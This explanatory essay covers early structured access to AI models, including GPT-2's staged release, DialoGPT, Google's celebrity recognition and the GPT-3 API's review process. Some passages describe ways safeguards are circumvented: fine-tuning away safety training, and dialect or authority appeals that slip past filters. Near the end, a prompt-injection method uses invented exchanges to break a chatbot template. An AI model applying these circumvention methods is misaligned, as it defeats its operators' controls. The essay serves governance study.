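# Early cases of structured access to AI models and what they show about design choices

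## What structured access is and what a developer has to decide

Structured access lets people use an artificial intelligence (AI) model without giving them a copy of it. The developer keeps the model on computers it controls, and users send requests and receive answers on conditions the developer sets. A company that builds someone else's hosted model into its product has this kind of access, and so does a researcher who tests the model from outside.

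Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, named the practice in *Structured access* (2022), a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook on AI Governance*. The first version called it "structured capability access". Under structured access, a developer arranges "controlled, arm's length interactions" with an AI system instead of distributing it openly. The aim is to let people use the system's safe capabilities while keeping the dangerous ones out of general circulation. Developers were already doing this when Shevlane wrote, and his leading example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had offered through a controlled interface since 2020.

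### Published weights and hosted models

Above all, a developer keeps back the model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who obtains the weights avoids that expense and, with suitable hardware, can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of new examples. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, but it can also undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests.

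A developer that has published weights cannot get them back. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to casual misuse. But a determined person can look for a copy that somebody else has stored or uploaded again. If the model has a fault, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

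A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, and users reach it through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Because every request passes through machines the developer controls, the developer can repair the model for everyone at once or turn away a particular customer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. The host can do none of these things to a copy that a user has downloaded. Even with a hosted model, the developer cannot take back text or code that the model has already produced for users.

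Developers often learn what a model is good or bad for only after people start using it. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's summary of his chapter for a general audience, connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects become apparent only once they are irreversible. A host can watch for these effects as people use the model and then narrow what it may do.

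Hosting is one of several options between secrecy and publication. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. Structured access corresponds to the hosted and API levels. A developer can also send weights only to approved applicants, but they then possess the model, and the developer must rely largely on their promises.

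### Information and tools

Shevlane wrote amid a debate about "publication norms", in which AI researchers asked how much of their work (the paper, the code, the weights) to make public. Participants in that debate treat a model as information. Shevlane adds that a model is also a tool, which people can use without learning what is inside it. A keycard, for example, stores a code, but its holder can open the door without knowing the code. The building's manager can cancel the card later, whereas information can't be taken back once it is disclosed.

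A developer who controls only what information to release is left with unsatisfactory compromises. In 2019 Microsoft published DialoGPT, a model that writes conversational replies, but left out the decoder, the code that turns the model's numerical output into sentences. Skilled programmers could write a decoder themselves. Shevlane discusses this case and sees no good middle ground in such partial releases. If a release is complete enough for outside researchers to use, capable people can also misuse it, and removing more parts hinders the researchers too. Hosting avoids this problem by letting people use the complete model without having a copy of it.

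### Two families of control

Shevlane divides the controls into two kinds. Use controls limit who may use a model, what they may use it for, and what it will do for them. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model or making their own version of it.

Use controls do not last long on their own. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for malicious software and then gives users the weights, they can change the weights that produce the refusals. Lermen and colleagues, whose experiment Toh and Jain cite, spent under $200 on computing to remove the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. A rule in the licence is no more reliable if the developer cannot see who is breaking it.

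The other way to escape a developer's controls is to reproduce the model. A thief could copy the weights from the developer's servers, or a customer could collect many of the model's answers and train a second model on them, which is called distillation. The copy may be worse than the original, but it comes without the developer's rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft up to December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Developers rely partly on contracts to prevent distillation. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the rules that 30 developers set for users of their large general-purpose models. Six explicitly forbade training another model on the outputs, and 16 more forbade using the model to build a competing service, which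 rules out much of the same activity.

A developer could install a locked model on the user's own hardware, but the user would then have unlimited time to try to break the lock, with nobody watching. This is why Shevlane considers structured access most effective when the model runs in the cloud, where the user has no physical access to the hardware.

Controls can also be either part of the software or procedures that people carry out. Shevlane gives the example of a developer that does not want its language model used for medical diagnosis. A software control might be a filter that detects and blocks requests for a diagnosis. A procedural control might be a clause in the terms of use, a question on the application form about the customer's planned product, or a follow-up by staff on a suspicious account.

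A developer has good reason to use both kinds, because each can catch things the other misses. A filter checks every request, but only its text, and a patient describing symptoms may type much the same words as a novelist or a medical student. An application form requires applicants to state their purpose, but they can lie. Klyman thinks written policies may restrain companies, whose lawyers dislike risk, but are unlikely to change much about how the average person behaves. He also cites research in which unusual dialects and appeals to authority got prohibited content past filters.

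Shevlane uses firms that make DNA to order as a precedent from outside computing. A laboratory sends the firm a genetic sequence and receives the DNA, so it benefits from the firm's equipment without owning it. Before production, the firm can screen the sequence for resemblance to dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and refuse the order. The comparison makes screening the use of AI look somewhat easier than it is. A DNA firm can compare a sequence with a list of known pathogens, but a general-purpose language model accepts almost any input, and nobody has a list of all the harmful things a person might ask it to write.

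### Six decisions

A developer that chooses to host a model still has most decisions about access to make. Shevlane's account is relevant to six of them: whom to admit, for which uses, which functions to offer, how to monitor what users do, how much access to the model's internals to allow, and how to change or withdraw access later.

*Admission* can be open to anyone with an email address, managed through a waiting list, or limited to a short list of organisations whose identity the developer has verified. The criteria have been a weak point from the start. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reported that participants in a workshop on GPT-3 agreed that OpenAI could constrain use more easily through the API than if it had published the model, but left open who should get access and why. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures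 for Model Access Decisions* (2024) pointed out that OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities mentioned restricting some models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for deciding which parties were trusted.

Developers usually define the *permitted uses* by listing what they prohibit. Klyman counted 127 distinct prohibitions across his 30 developers, who disagreed widely about what to prohibit. Nine explicitly prohibited political content such as campaigning, and eight restricted medical advice. A broad prohibition is easy to write but can restrict people the developer did not mean to stop. For instance, a rule against content about illegal drugs also applies to a charity that advises drug users on reducing harm.

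*Functions* are what the model will do for a user who has been let in. The developer may withhold a feature from everybody or release it to some. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders an advantage over attackers, closely ties the functions users get to the decision about whom to admit. Its top tier, for organisations such as makers of major operating systems, would get the full model with minimal safeguards and could use it even to automate plainly malicious operations. The general public would get a baseline version with safeguards against such uses. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues that access in practice also depends on resources, usability and usefulness, so a function that is formally open to all may reach few people.

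A developer that hosts its model also has to decide how to *monitor* use. It can run automatic checks on requests, have staff read samples, or act only on complaints. Close monitoring makes the rules enforceable, but it also means the developer handles whatever users type, some of it private or commercially sensitive. Klyman warns that this could lead to privacy breaches where data protection is poor. Developers that publish weights don't face this trade-off because they have few ways of observing use.

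*Depth* is how far access extends into the model's inner workings, as distinct from the tasks it performs. At the shallowest level, a user sends text and gets text back. Shevlane describes how OpenAI deepened access to GPT-3 over time by letting users fine-tune the model on their own data and obtain embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a piece of text. He wanted labs to give researchers still more, including copies from earlier stages of training to study through the interface, and a way to submit code that the lab would run on the model, returning only the results. But deeper access may help an attacker reconstruct the model, and Shevlane considered it an open research question how much a lab can show before that happens.

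Finally, the developer needs a way to *change or withdraw access*. It can suspend a customer, remove a function, tighten a filter, or shut the model down, and it can relax its rules as it gains confidence. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small, selected group of deployers, because the developer can then update or decommission every instance with minimal disruption. The disruption grows as more businesses come to depend on the service, so the developer may find it harder to restrict or withdraw access later.

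All six decisions normally rest with the developer, and critics object that this concentrates power in a few companies.

### What kind of evidence there is

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the developers that made them. Developers explain their reasons and sometimes report results, but they have an interest in how their decisions are seen. They also have commercial reasons to keep a model private. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's choice to put GPT-3 behind an API was framed as a safety decision, and calls it the company's most consequential commercial decision as well. Shevlane himself acknowledges that labs may keep models private to stay ahead of competitors. A safety control can still be useful when the developer has a commercial motive, but its existence is then poor evidence that the developer judged the danger to be serious.

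There is little public information about how developers enforce their policies. Klyman reports on transparency disclosures from 14 developers. Ten gave some high-level detail about how they enforced their policies, eight stated whether users could appeal, and seven stated whether they gave users a justification. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. An outsider cannot tell from this whether users followed the policy, filters blocked violations first, or Google made little effort to find them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of major developers, found that post-deployment usage and impact were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the index had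 added new criteria and companies.

The early cases also lack a comparison group. Measuring the effect of an access rule would ideally involve comparing the same model, in the same period, under two different rules. Developers have generally chosen one set of rules and then altered it while the model, the users and the surrounding technology were also changing. If little harm came to light under strict rules, the rules may have prevented it, or there may have been little to prevent. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* described empirical evidence on the risks and benefits of different access regimes as "generally lacking".

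Some accounts come from outside the companies. Shevlane's doctoral thesis at Oxford, *The artefacts of intelligence*, examines attempts to govern how AI researchers share their work, using OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, as its case study. Research like this can reconstruct what a developer decided and how others in the field responded, but it cannot supply the missing comparison.

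## Staged release and restricted features before GPT-3, 2019–2020

Before GPT-3, developers who worried about how people would use a language model mostly held part of it back. OpenAI delayed the larger versions of GPT-2, and Microsoft left a piece of code out of DialoGPT. Google instead kept a face recognition feature on its own servers and opened it only to approved customers.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

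OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and GPT-2 could continue a user's opening line with several coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI declined to release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It published a much smaller version instead and described this as an experiment in responsible disclosure. Its concerns included fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, and it set them out again in its report on the whole process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

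OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by number of parameters, or weights. It released the smallest, with 124 million parameters, in February. In May it released the 355-million version and a collection of text written by all four models, so that other researchers could build detectors and look for bias before the larger models were public. It released the 774-million version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November, as the AI news site Synced (2019) reported that day.

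OpenAI reasoned that larger models write coherent text more reliably and so are more useful to someone with bad intentions. Spacing out the releases gave it time to see what people did with each model before deciding on the next. The stated schedule was provisional. In August, OpenAI planned to release the largest model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that.

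Four institutions studied the models during the delay, under a non-commercial legal agreement that OpenAI also published for others to reuse. Cornell University tested how credible people found the models' text. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether a detector could still recognise GPT-2's text after fine-tuning.

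### What OpenAI learned about misuse

By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had to monitor online forums for such evidence because people ran the released models on their own machines. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* describes some discussion of misuse there, mostly after the press coverage in February, among people who showed little technical understanding of machine learning. This discussion had died down by mid-May. OpenAI conceded that this did not rule out misuse, since capable groups, such as those working for governments, are much harder to observe.

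So the finding is weak evidence that the delay prevented misuse. Misuse may have been rare because OpenAI withheld the better models, or because GPT-2 was of little use to propagandists who could already hire writers. OpenAI may also have missed some misuse.

OpenAI could delay only its own model. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some outsiders cooperated. The Allen Institute for AI, working with the University of Washington, adopted a staged release for its own text generator, and a student at the Technical University of Munich who had tried to reproduce the largest GPT-2 decided not to publish the result. Two Brown University students published their replication in August. Other developers released larger language models between then and November, which OpenAI acknowledged when it released the last version of GPT-2. It said it kept to the schedule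 to give the research community a test case of a full staged release. This was a reasonable aim, but by then it had little to do with keeping a dangerous capability out of circulation.

Critics had objected from the start to the way OpenAI presented its decision. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, argued in February 2019 that the release strategy could have been much better, whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model. The EFF welcomed a debate about cheap, convincing machine-written text, but thought it risky to hint at dangers without backing up the claim. OpenAI had held back the full model, the training code and the full dataset, so outsiders had little way to check how serious the danger was. OpenAI partly addressed this complaint through the later release stages and the partnerships.

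### Why GPT-2 was not structured access

In *Structured access*, Shevlane calls GPT-2 an example of selective disclosure, meaning that the developer controlled what information it published and when, but not how people used it afterwards.

Model size is a very imprecise control. OpenAI hoped that the smaller models would be worse at writing fake news, and they were, but they were also worse at everything else, including the harmless tasks people wanted them for. Increases in size also didn't match increases in danger very well. In the Cornell surveys, people gave text from the 1.5-billion-parameter model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.07 for the 355-million one. On that measure, the improvement OpenAI withheld during the last three months of the delay was very small.

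OpenAI also had no control over modification. Anyone who downloaded GPT-2 could fine-tune it, and the Middlebury researchers trained versions that produced propaganda for four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. A small model fine-tuned for one harmful purpose may serve that purpose better than a larger model that hasn't been adapted, and the staged release schedule did not account for this.

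OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the text written by the largest model. OpenAI judged this rate too low for a detector to work on its own and recommended combining it with human judgement and information about the text's source. A detector might help a social media company find machine-written posts, but it does not let the developer stop the person producing them.

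A staged release is useful mainly for the time it provides, if somebody uses it. Solaiman, first author of OpenAI's report, who later reviewed release methods more generally, notes that there is no standard interval and that substantial research on social effects can take from several weeks to years. The developer must also keep the unreleased version secure. Stability AI tried a similar sequence in 2022, offering its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release.

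### DialoGPT without its decoder

In November 2019, Microsoft's researchers were less worried about propagandists than about what their own model might say in an ordinary conversation. *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) described a conversational model based on GPT-2 and trained on 147 million exchanges from the discussion site Reddit. The researchers had removed replies containing phrases from a large list of offensive terms and had excluded many of the site's forums. The model still sometimes produced toxic replies, and it could agree with unethical statements.

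They published the weights but not the decoder. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary of 50,257 words and parts of words. The decoder picks one entry, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is finished. Without a decoder, a user gets only lists of probabilities.

But a decoder is a short, generic program. The paper names the method, top-K sampling, in the same sentence that carries the footnote about withholding the code. In this method, the program picks at random from a fixed number of the most likely entries. In January 2020 Microsoft updated DialoGPT's GitHub page with links to decoding scripts by outside programmers, including one for running the model as a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram. On the same page, Microsoft explained that its own script was available by invitation only, because of the toxic replies. The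 project's official web page, Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (2019), also directed readers to a ten-line script from Hugging Face.

The missing code therefore delayed only people who could neither write ten lines of Python nor follow a link to a substitute. Shevlane concedes that users determined enough to find a substitute might be more responsible on average, but he considers this a very imprecise and insecure way to control use. There is little reason to expect these users to be more responsible, since someone who wants a bot to harass people has as much motive to look for a script as a researcher who wants to study offensive replies. Once either finds one, they have the whole model. Zhang and colleagues said that the study of such replies was a major motive for the release, so leaving out the code hindered research they hoped to encourage.

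Microsoft also ran an invitation-only live demonstration of a conversational agent with toxicity controls. This was structured access on a small scale, because Microsoft could choose who took part and filter the replies before anyone saw them. But the weights were also public, so people who were not invited could run the unfiltered model themselves.

### A fixed list of celebrities

In December 2018, Google announced that it would not sell general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked out how to prevent abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Google Cloud pauses facial recognition offering to work out responsible use challenges*. With a general-purpose service, a customer supplies photographs of anyone, and the software finds the same people in other images. The same service could help a film archive label its footage or help a police force follow demonstrators.

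Google later offered film and television companies a much narrower feature. According to Google Cloud's developer documentation, *Celebrity recognition*, the software finds a face in an image and compares it with a gallery that Google has assembled. If there is a match, it returns the celebrity's name, an identifier and the position of the face. Given a picture of someone's neighbour, the software should find a face but return no name.

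The gallery held thousands of people, mainly actors and athletes who voluntarily appear on screen for a living. Customers could not add anyone to it, even for private use. When Google Cloud launched the feature, it said this was to prevent anyone from expanding the tool into a more general one. Google built the restriction into the service and ran the software on its own servers, so customers could not alter the gallery themselves, and Google did not have to trust them to respect the restriction or catch them breaking it.

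Google also restricted who could use the feature. VentureBeat reported that customers had to be media and entertainment companies, or partners approved by such companies, and had to pass a manual review. On the Google Cloud application form, Google asked for a workplace email address, a company name and the identifier of the project that would use the feature, and promised a reply within seven days. Celebrities who did not want to be recognised could opt out with a separate form, and anyone who suspected misuse could report it with another.

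Several of these rules came from an assessment of the feature's likely effects on human rights by BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit organisation. BSR's *Google CR API HRIA Executive Summary* recommended a narrow definition of celebrity because people who have sought a public role have, to some degree, consented to public attention. It also recommended the opt-out, though that helps only celebrities who have heard of the feature.

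A fixed gallery could not prevent every misuse. A government censor might use it to find and remove films with a performer who had displeased the government, and changing the gallery would not prevent this unless that performer was removed. BSR's concerns included surveillance and censorship, which Google planned to address with contract terms limiting the feature to professionally filmed material that the customer owned or had adequate consent to use. The design limited whom the software could name, while the review and the contract covered who could use it and on what footage. These documents show how Google meant the feature to work, but not how customers used it.

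Google eventually withdrew the feature, which OpenAI cannot do with GPT-2. Google Cloud marked it as deprecated on 16 September 2024 and scheduled the shutdown for 16 September 2025, without giving a reason. Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations* lists the same dates for the video version.

### Microsoft's Limited Access services

Microsoft took a similar approach with services that have no fixed list of people. In 2021 it offered Custom Neural Voice, which makes a synthetic version of a person's voice, only to customers whose applications it approved, and it required a recorded statement of consent from the speaker. In June 2022 it announced that customers would have to apply for facial recognition as well, and it began to withdraw features that inferred a person's emotional state, age or gender from a photograph. Microsoft calls the services that require approval "Limited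 Access".

In documentation from July 2025, Microsoft still classed its facial recognition services as Limited Access. Its rules for celebrity recognition were stricter than Google's in some ways. Only customers who worked directly with a Microsoft account team were eligible. They could use the feature only for the purposes they had selected when they registered, and Microsoft could ask them to reverify their information periodically. Other image analysis features in the same product, such as describing a photograph, required no registration. In a guide from May 2026, Microsoft still referred customers to its Face API if they needed to identify people.

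### From narrow functions to general ones

The less a developer can limit one of these services by design, the more it has to rely on knowing its customers. Google could build most of its restriction into the gallery because the feature did one thing and its dangerous use, naming a private person, was easy to define. The restriction also made the feature less useful, since a documentary maker could not use it to identify an unknown witness in her own footage. A voice service has to accept new voices to serve its purpose, so Microsoft checked for consent and asked what the voice was for. A service that identifies faces from a customer's own photographs is also hard to limit by design.

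A text generator is even harder to limit by design. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* lists help with prose, poetry and programming among the benefits of models like GPT-2, but the same ability to write a plausible news story is useful to both novelists and propagandists. No developer could list every acceptable sentence. OpenAI weakened the whole model and Microsoft removed a component, and both restrictions affected good and bad uses alike. To separate the two, a developer has to ask who is using the model and for what, and has to host the model to be able to cut off customers whose answers turn out to be false.

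## The GPT-3 private beta and its review of applications, 2020–2021

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI opened an API for GPT-3 to a limited group of customers, who could send the model almost any English text and receive a continuation. The model stayed on servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud. By September, OpenAI required customers to submit any product they built on GPT-3 for review before launching it.

### Three reasons for an API

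In its launch post, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the model. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that few organisations apart from large companies could have used the weights, while a hosted service would make the models available to smaller businesses. OpenAI could also still adjust access if some use turned out to be harmful.

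The second reason was true but incomplete. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2, and VentureBeat cited estimates that it needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory and had cost over $12 million to train. This explains why OpenAI offered a hosted service, but not why it didn't release the weights as well. Small firms could then have used the API while well-equipped universities ran their own copies.

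The choice of an API can't show which of the remaining reasons, revenue or misuse, mattered more, because a company interested only in sales or only in safety could have made it. Shevlane, in *Structured access*, thinks both motives played a part. OpenAI listed revenue first. In a 2019 statement later quoted by the technology blog TechTalks, it had written that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but "would mean changing our focus", and that it would license its technology instead. A year later it was selling a product, so the need for revenue must have mattered a good deal. When OpenAI (2024) explained the decision again, in a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, it repeated the reasons of revenue and misuse but left out running costs.

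The review of applications is better evidence than the API that OpenAI worried about misuse, because the review worked against the company's commercial interest. Reviewing products takes staff time, and every refusal loses a paying customer. This evidence is still not conclusive, since a company may also turn customers away to protect its reputation.

### From the waiting list to a live product

Customers joined a waiting list by filling in a form, which asked for a brief description of the intended use and any initial thoughts on its benefits and risks. By September 2020 OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications. Flowrite's *How we got access to GPT-3 in 5 days* (2020), an account by a start-up that makes an email-writing tool, shows that applicants could only guess how OpenAI chose among them. Flowrite's founders decided that the form alone would not be enough. They had seen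 on Twitter that an email to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, could speed things up, so they wrote to him and also sent a photograph of themselves with a message drawn on a flip chart. OpenAI admitted them five days after they applied. Persistence could therefore get an applicant past thousands of others, though this case doesn't show that OpenAI skipped its checks.

The waiting list was also a weak check on what people would build. In *What it takes to build a product with OpenAI GPT-3*, Garg advised other developers to apply as early as possible, even with a rough idea, because the finished product could differ from the application as long as it followed OpenAI's guidelines.

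OpenAI seems to have recognised the need for a later check. In its launch post, *OpenAI API* (2020), as it stood on 31 July, the company wrote that it had individually vetted the beta's users and would cut off harmful uses, but it did not mention a review of products. In the version updated on 18 September, about three months after the launch, it also described a mandatory "production review" before an application could go live.

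Between admission and review, customers had experimental access. They could try out prompts, the passages of text they sent to the model, on a web page called the Playground. They received a key, a secret code that let their own software call the API. They could test a product without approval only on a small scale. According to Packt's *Going live*, a chapter in a 2021 guide for developers, OpenAI considered an application live once it served GPT-3's output to more than five people, including the developer's colleagues. A developer who launched without approval risked losing the key without warning and being permanently blocked from the API.

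To go further, the customer filled in a pre-launch review form. OpenAI asked for a summary of the product in at most five lines, the maximum length of the user's input and the model's output, a description of the expected users, and the measures against misuse. It also wanted a video of up to two minutes for each feature, including at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. This was sensible, because the reviewers would have learned little about safety from a demonstration with only well-behaved users. But the customer could choose a bad input that the product handled well.

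OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information, or a refusal. Approval covered only the product as submitted, so developers had to apply again to add a feature. Garg compares the process to Apple's App Store review, though developers hosted their GPT-3 products wherever they liked. After approval, OpenAI could therefore see only the requests a product sent to the API, not the product itself.

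OpenAI could still terminate access later. In July it had said it would do so for uses that cause physical or mental harm, such as harassment, intentional deception and spam. The September version of the list added uses intended to cause harm and applications with "insufficient guardrails to limit misuse by end users". The second addition mattered because it made developers responsible for the behavior of users OpenAI had never vetted, as the makers of the text adventure game AI Dungeon found in 2021. OpenAI ended the waiting list in November 2021 but still required approval for production-scale applications, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021).

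### Five questions and three classes of use

In a production review, OpenAI asked whether it currently supported the proposed kind of use, how open-ended and how risky the application was, how the developer planned to address misuse, and who the end users were.

These questions are about safety and barely touch on the quality of the business idea. In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, on OpenAI's developer forum, jkane asked whether this was the right way to read the process. An OpenAI staff member confirmed that the review's primary purpose was to make sure products were safe, and said that OpenAI tried to give feedback with each refusal so that the developer could amend the product. OpenAI's guidelines defined safety broadly. The definition, quoted in *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021), covers physical, psychological and social harm, including distress and misinformation.

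The guidelines sorted uses into three classes, and Shevlane gives an example of each. OpenAI considered extracting keywords from a passage generally safe. A keyword extractor mostly returns words already in the text, so it is of little use to a propagandist. OpenAI did not allow spam, and it judged tools for writing social media posts case by case, depending on such things as the sensitivity of the subject. Garg's list of disallowed uses includes medical and legal advice, political output, and bots that post to social media without a person checking the text.

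Most of the difficulty was with the middle class of products. In another forum thread, *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer quoted guidelines under which OpenAI "sometimes" approved tools that summarise text if they accepted no more than a paragraph and blocked unsafe output. In the thread that jkane started, one participant couldn't tell whether a grey-area product was likely to pass after a review or very unlikely to pass without an exceptional defence. Several developers asked for examples of successful applications. Published decisions would have helped them and let outsiders check whether OpenAI treated similar products alike.

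OpenAI also revised its rules on permitted uses. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI clarified in February 2021 that it did not permit tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts, and two weeks later it added detailed requirements for uses it evaluated case by case. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that a rule change had ruled out their company's application halfway through development.

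### Open-ended and constrained applications

One of OpenAI's five questions was how open-ended an application was, which it described as a key factor in approval. It was most concerned about applications that allow "frictionless generation of large amounts of customizable text via arbitrary prompts". Such an application sends any prompt to GPT-3 and returns whatever GPT-3 writes, so its users have almost the same access as an approved customer without having applied. For this reason, Garg's list of disallowed products also included copies of the Playground for people without their own key.

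A constrained application uses the same model but gives its users only part of what the model can do. OpenAI recommended several ways of adding constraints, and they work against different kinds of harm:

- A *human in the loop* reads the text before it has any effect, as when someone checks a drafted email before sending it. This helps against mistakes. It does nothing against deliberate misuse if the person checking the text is the one who wants to misuse it.
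- *User restrictions* make it harder to use the product anonymously. In later guidance, OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, the company suggests requiring users to log in, and says that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further.
- *Filters* and other processing of the output can remove unsuitable text before the user sees it.
- *Length limits* make a product less useful for writing, say, a complete fake news article.
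- *Monitoring* by the developer can reveal a user who suddenly makes far more requests than usual, or who keeps returning to a suspicious keyword.
- *Topic limits* keep the product to the subject it was approved for.

Some of these limits are easier to get around than others. The limit for summarising tools was 150 tokens, or about a short paragraph (a token is a word or part of a word, about four characters long). After the discussion, the developer who had quoted this rule thought OpenAI might approve a product that cut a 600-token text into four pieces and summarised each separately. In that case the limit would apply to each request but hardly restrict the user.

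Chatbots were especially hard to constrain because people expect to be able to say anything to them. One forum answer, in *Is it allowed if I use the API for an open-ended Conversational AI?*, was that the risks were too high because users might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it, or ask it for medical or legal advice. Another developer, who was planning an open-ended chatbot, expected extreme scrutiny rather than a flat refusal. His list of forbidden topics in *Safety guidance* included financial advice, romance and loneliness. He also noticed that the guidelines and OpenAI's safety advice did not mention children, although children already talked to voice assistants.

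In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, OpenAI defended its restrictions by citing the danger of false medical information, discriminatory statements and encouragement of self-harm. It wanted chatbots to have a clear business purpose or some other clear value to the user. The developer who had complained replied that a character in a game is unlikely to mislead anyone about a medical emergency, and suspected that OpenAI had banned romantic conversation to avoid bad publicity. The objection has some merit, because a rule about topics ignores the setting, which the review was supposed to consider. But OpenAI had grounds for caution even if it also worried about publicity. A third participant described a general-knowledge chatbot that their team had built without a filter. It gave good advice about visiting Hawaii, but when asked about two racist words, it said that neither was racist.

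### A chatbot that answers only mathematics questions

Shevlane's example of a constrained application is a chatbot that answers only questions about mathematics. OpenAI's documentation in 2021 suggested that the company would probably accept such a product, though it wanted to avoid open-ended chatbots. A developer can build the mathematics chatbot without retraining GPT-3 by writing a template, which is a fixed piece of text that the developer's software sends to the API with every question.

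The template contains three questions with answers. The first two ask for the name of the long side of a triangle (hypotenuse) and the mathematical term for a whole number (integer). The third asks who was the Democratic candidate in the 1996 US presidential election, and the answer is an apology that the chatbot only deals with mathematics. The developer's software then adds the user's question and leaves its answer blank. GPT-3 fills in the blank, and the software shows the user only this text. Because GPT-3 tends to continue patterns in the prompt, the developer hopes it will answer mathematical questions and respond to others with an apology.

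A reviewer would probably have had few objections to the mathematics chatbot. Its subject is limited, and a wrong answer about triangles is usually less dangerous than one about chest pain. The developer could demonstrate the apology in the video and list the template among the measures against misuse. The question about end users might need more thought, since many of them could be schoolchildren. Packt's guide *Exploring GPT-3* builds a comparable product, which answers questions from a file of prepared answers. It concludes that the guidelines make this product "almost-always approvable", though approval isn't guaranteed. That product is more constrained than the mathematics chatbot, which has no file to keep it to correct answers.

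Once the chatbot was live, OpenAI would receive the whole template with each request. If the developer removed the example of a refusal, or replaced the template with one for writing political speeches, OpenAI could see the change. Shevlane says the provider could "in theory" notice a chatbot becoming more open-ended than the developer had promised. To do so, a person or program would have to compare the live prompts with the description in the developer's application.

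The template is a much weaker limit than Google's fixed gallery of celebrities. GPT-3 still has all its abilities when given the mathematics template, and the three examples only make some continuations more likely. It might answer a question about cookery because the only refusal in the template concerns an election. Some questions also belong to two subjects. For example, working out how many millilitres of a medicine to give a child of a certain weight is both arithmetic and medical advice.

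A user could also break the template on purpose. GPT-3 receives the developer's examples and the user's question as one continuous text, so a user can type a question followed by several invented exchanges in which the chatbot discusses politics, and GPT-3 may then continue the new pattern. This is a form of what is now called prompt injection. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends limiting the length of users' input partly to prevent it, since a short input leaves little room for invented exchanges. Restricting users to a menu of approved questions would rule out such exchanges entirely, but it would also prevent a student from asking about her own homework.

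OpenAI would have a fair chance of detecting the invented exchanges, since they look nothing like a mathematics question. The question about medicine would be harder to distinguish from ordinary homework. The template, the length limit and the monitoring are therefore more useful together than any one alone, but they still don't guarantee that the chatbot will stick to mathematics.

### The first content filter and the quotas

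OpenAI supplied a content filter that labelled text 0 (safe), 1 (sensitive) or 2 (unsafe), and advised developers not to show users anything labelled 2. In *How does the content filter work?*, Giada asked whether the filter relied on a blacklist, sentiment analysis or human judgement. OpenAI replied only that the filter gave one of the three labels and erred on the side of caution.

The developer's software had to send GPT-3's text to the filter in a separate request, read the label, and decide whether to show the text to the user. This confused some people. In *Applying the content filter*, a founder without a technical background had read that the maximum output should be one token and worried that the product could return only one word. That limit applied only to the filter, which needed one token to give its label. The arrangement gave developers flexibility, but the protection depended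 on each of them setting up the filter correctly and leaving it on.

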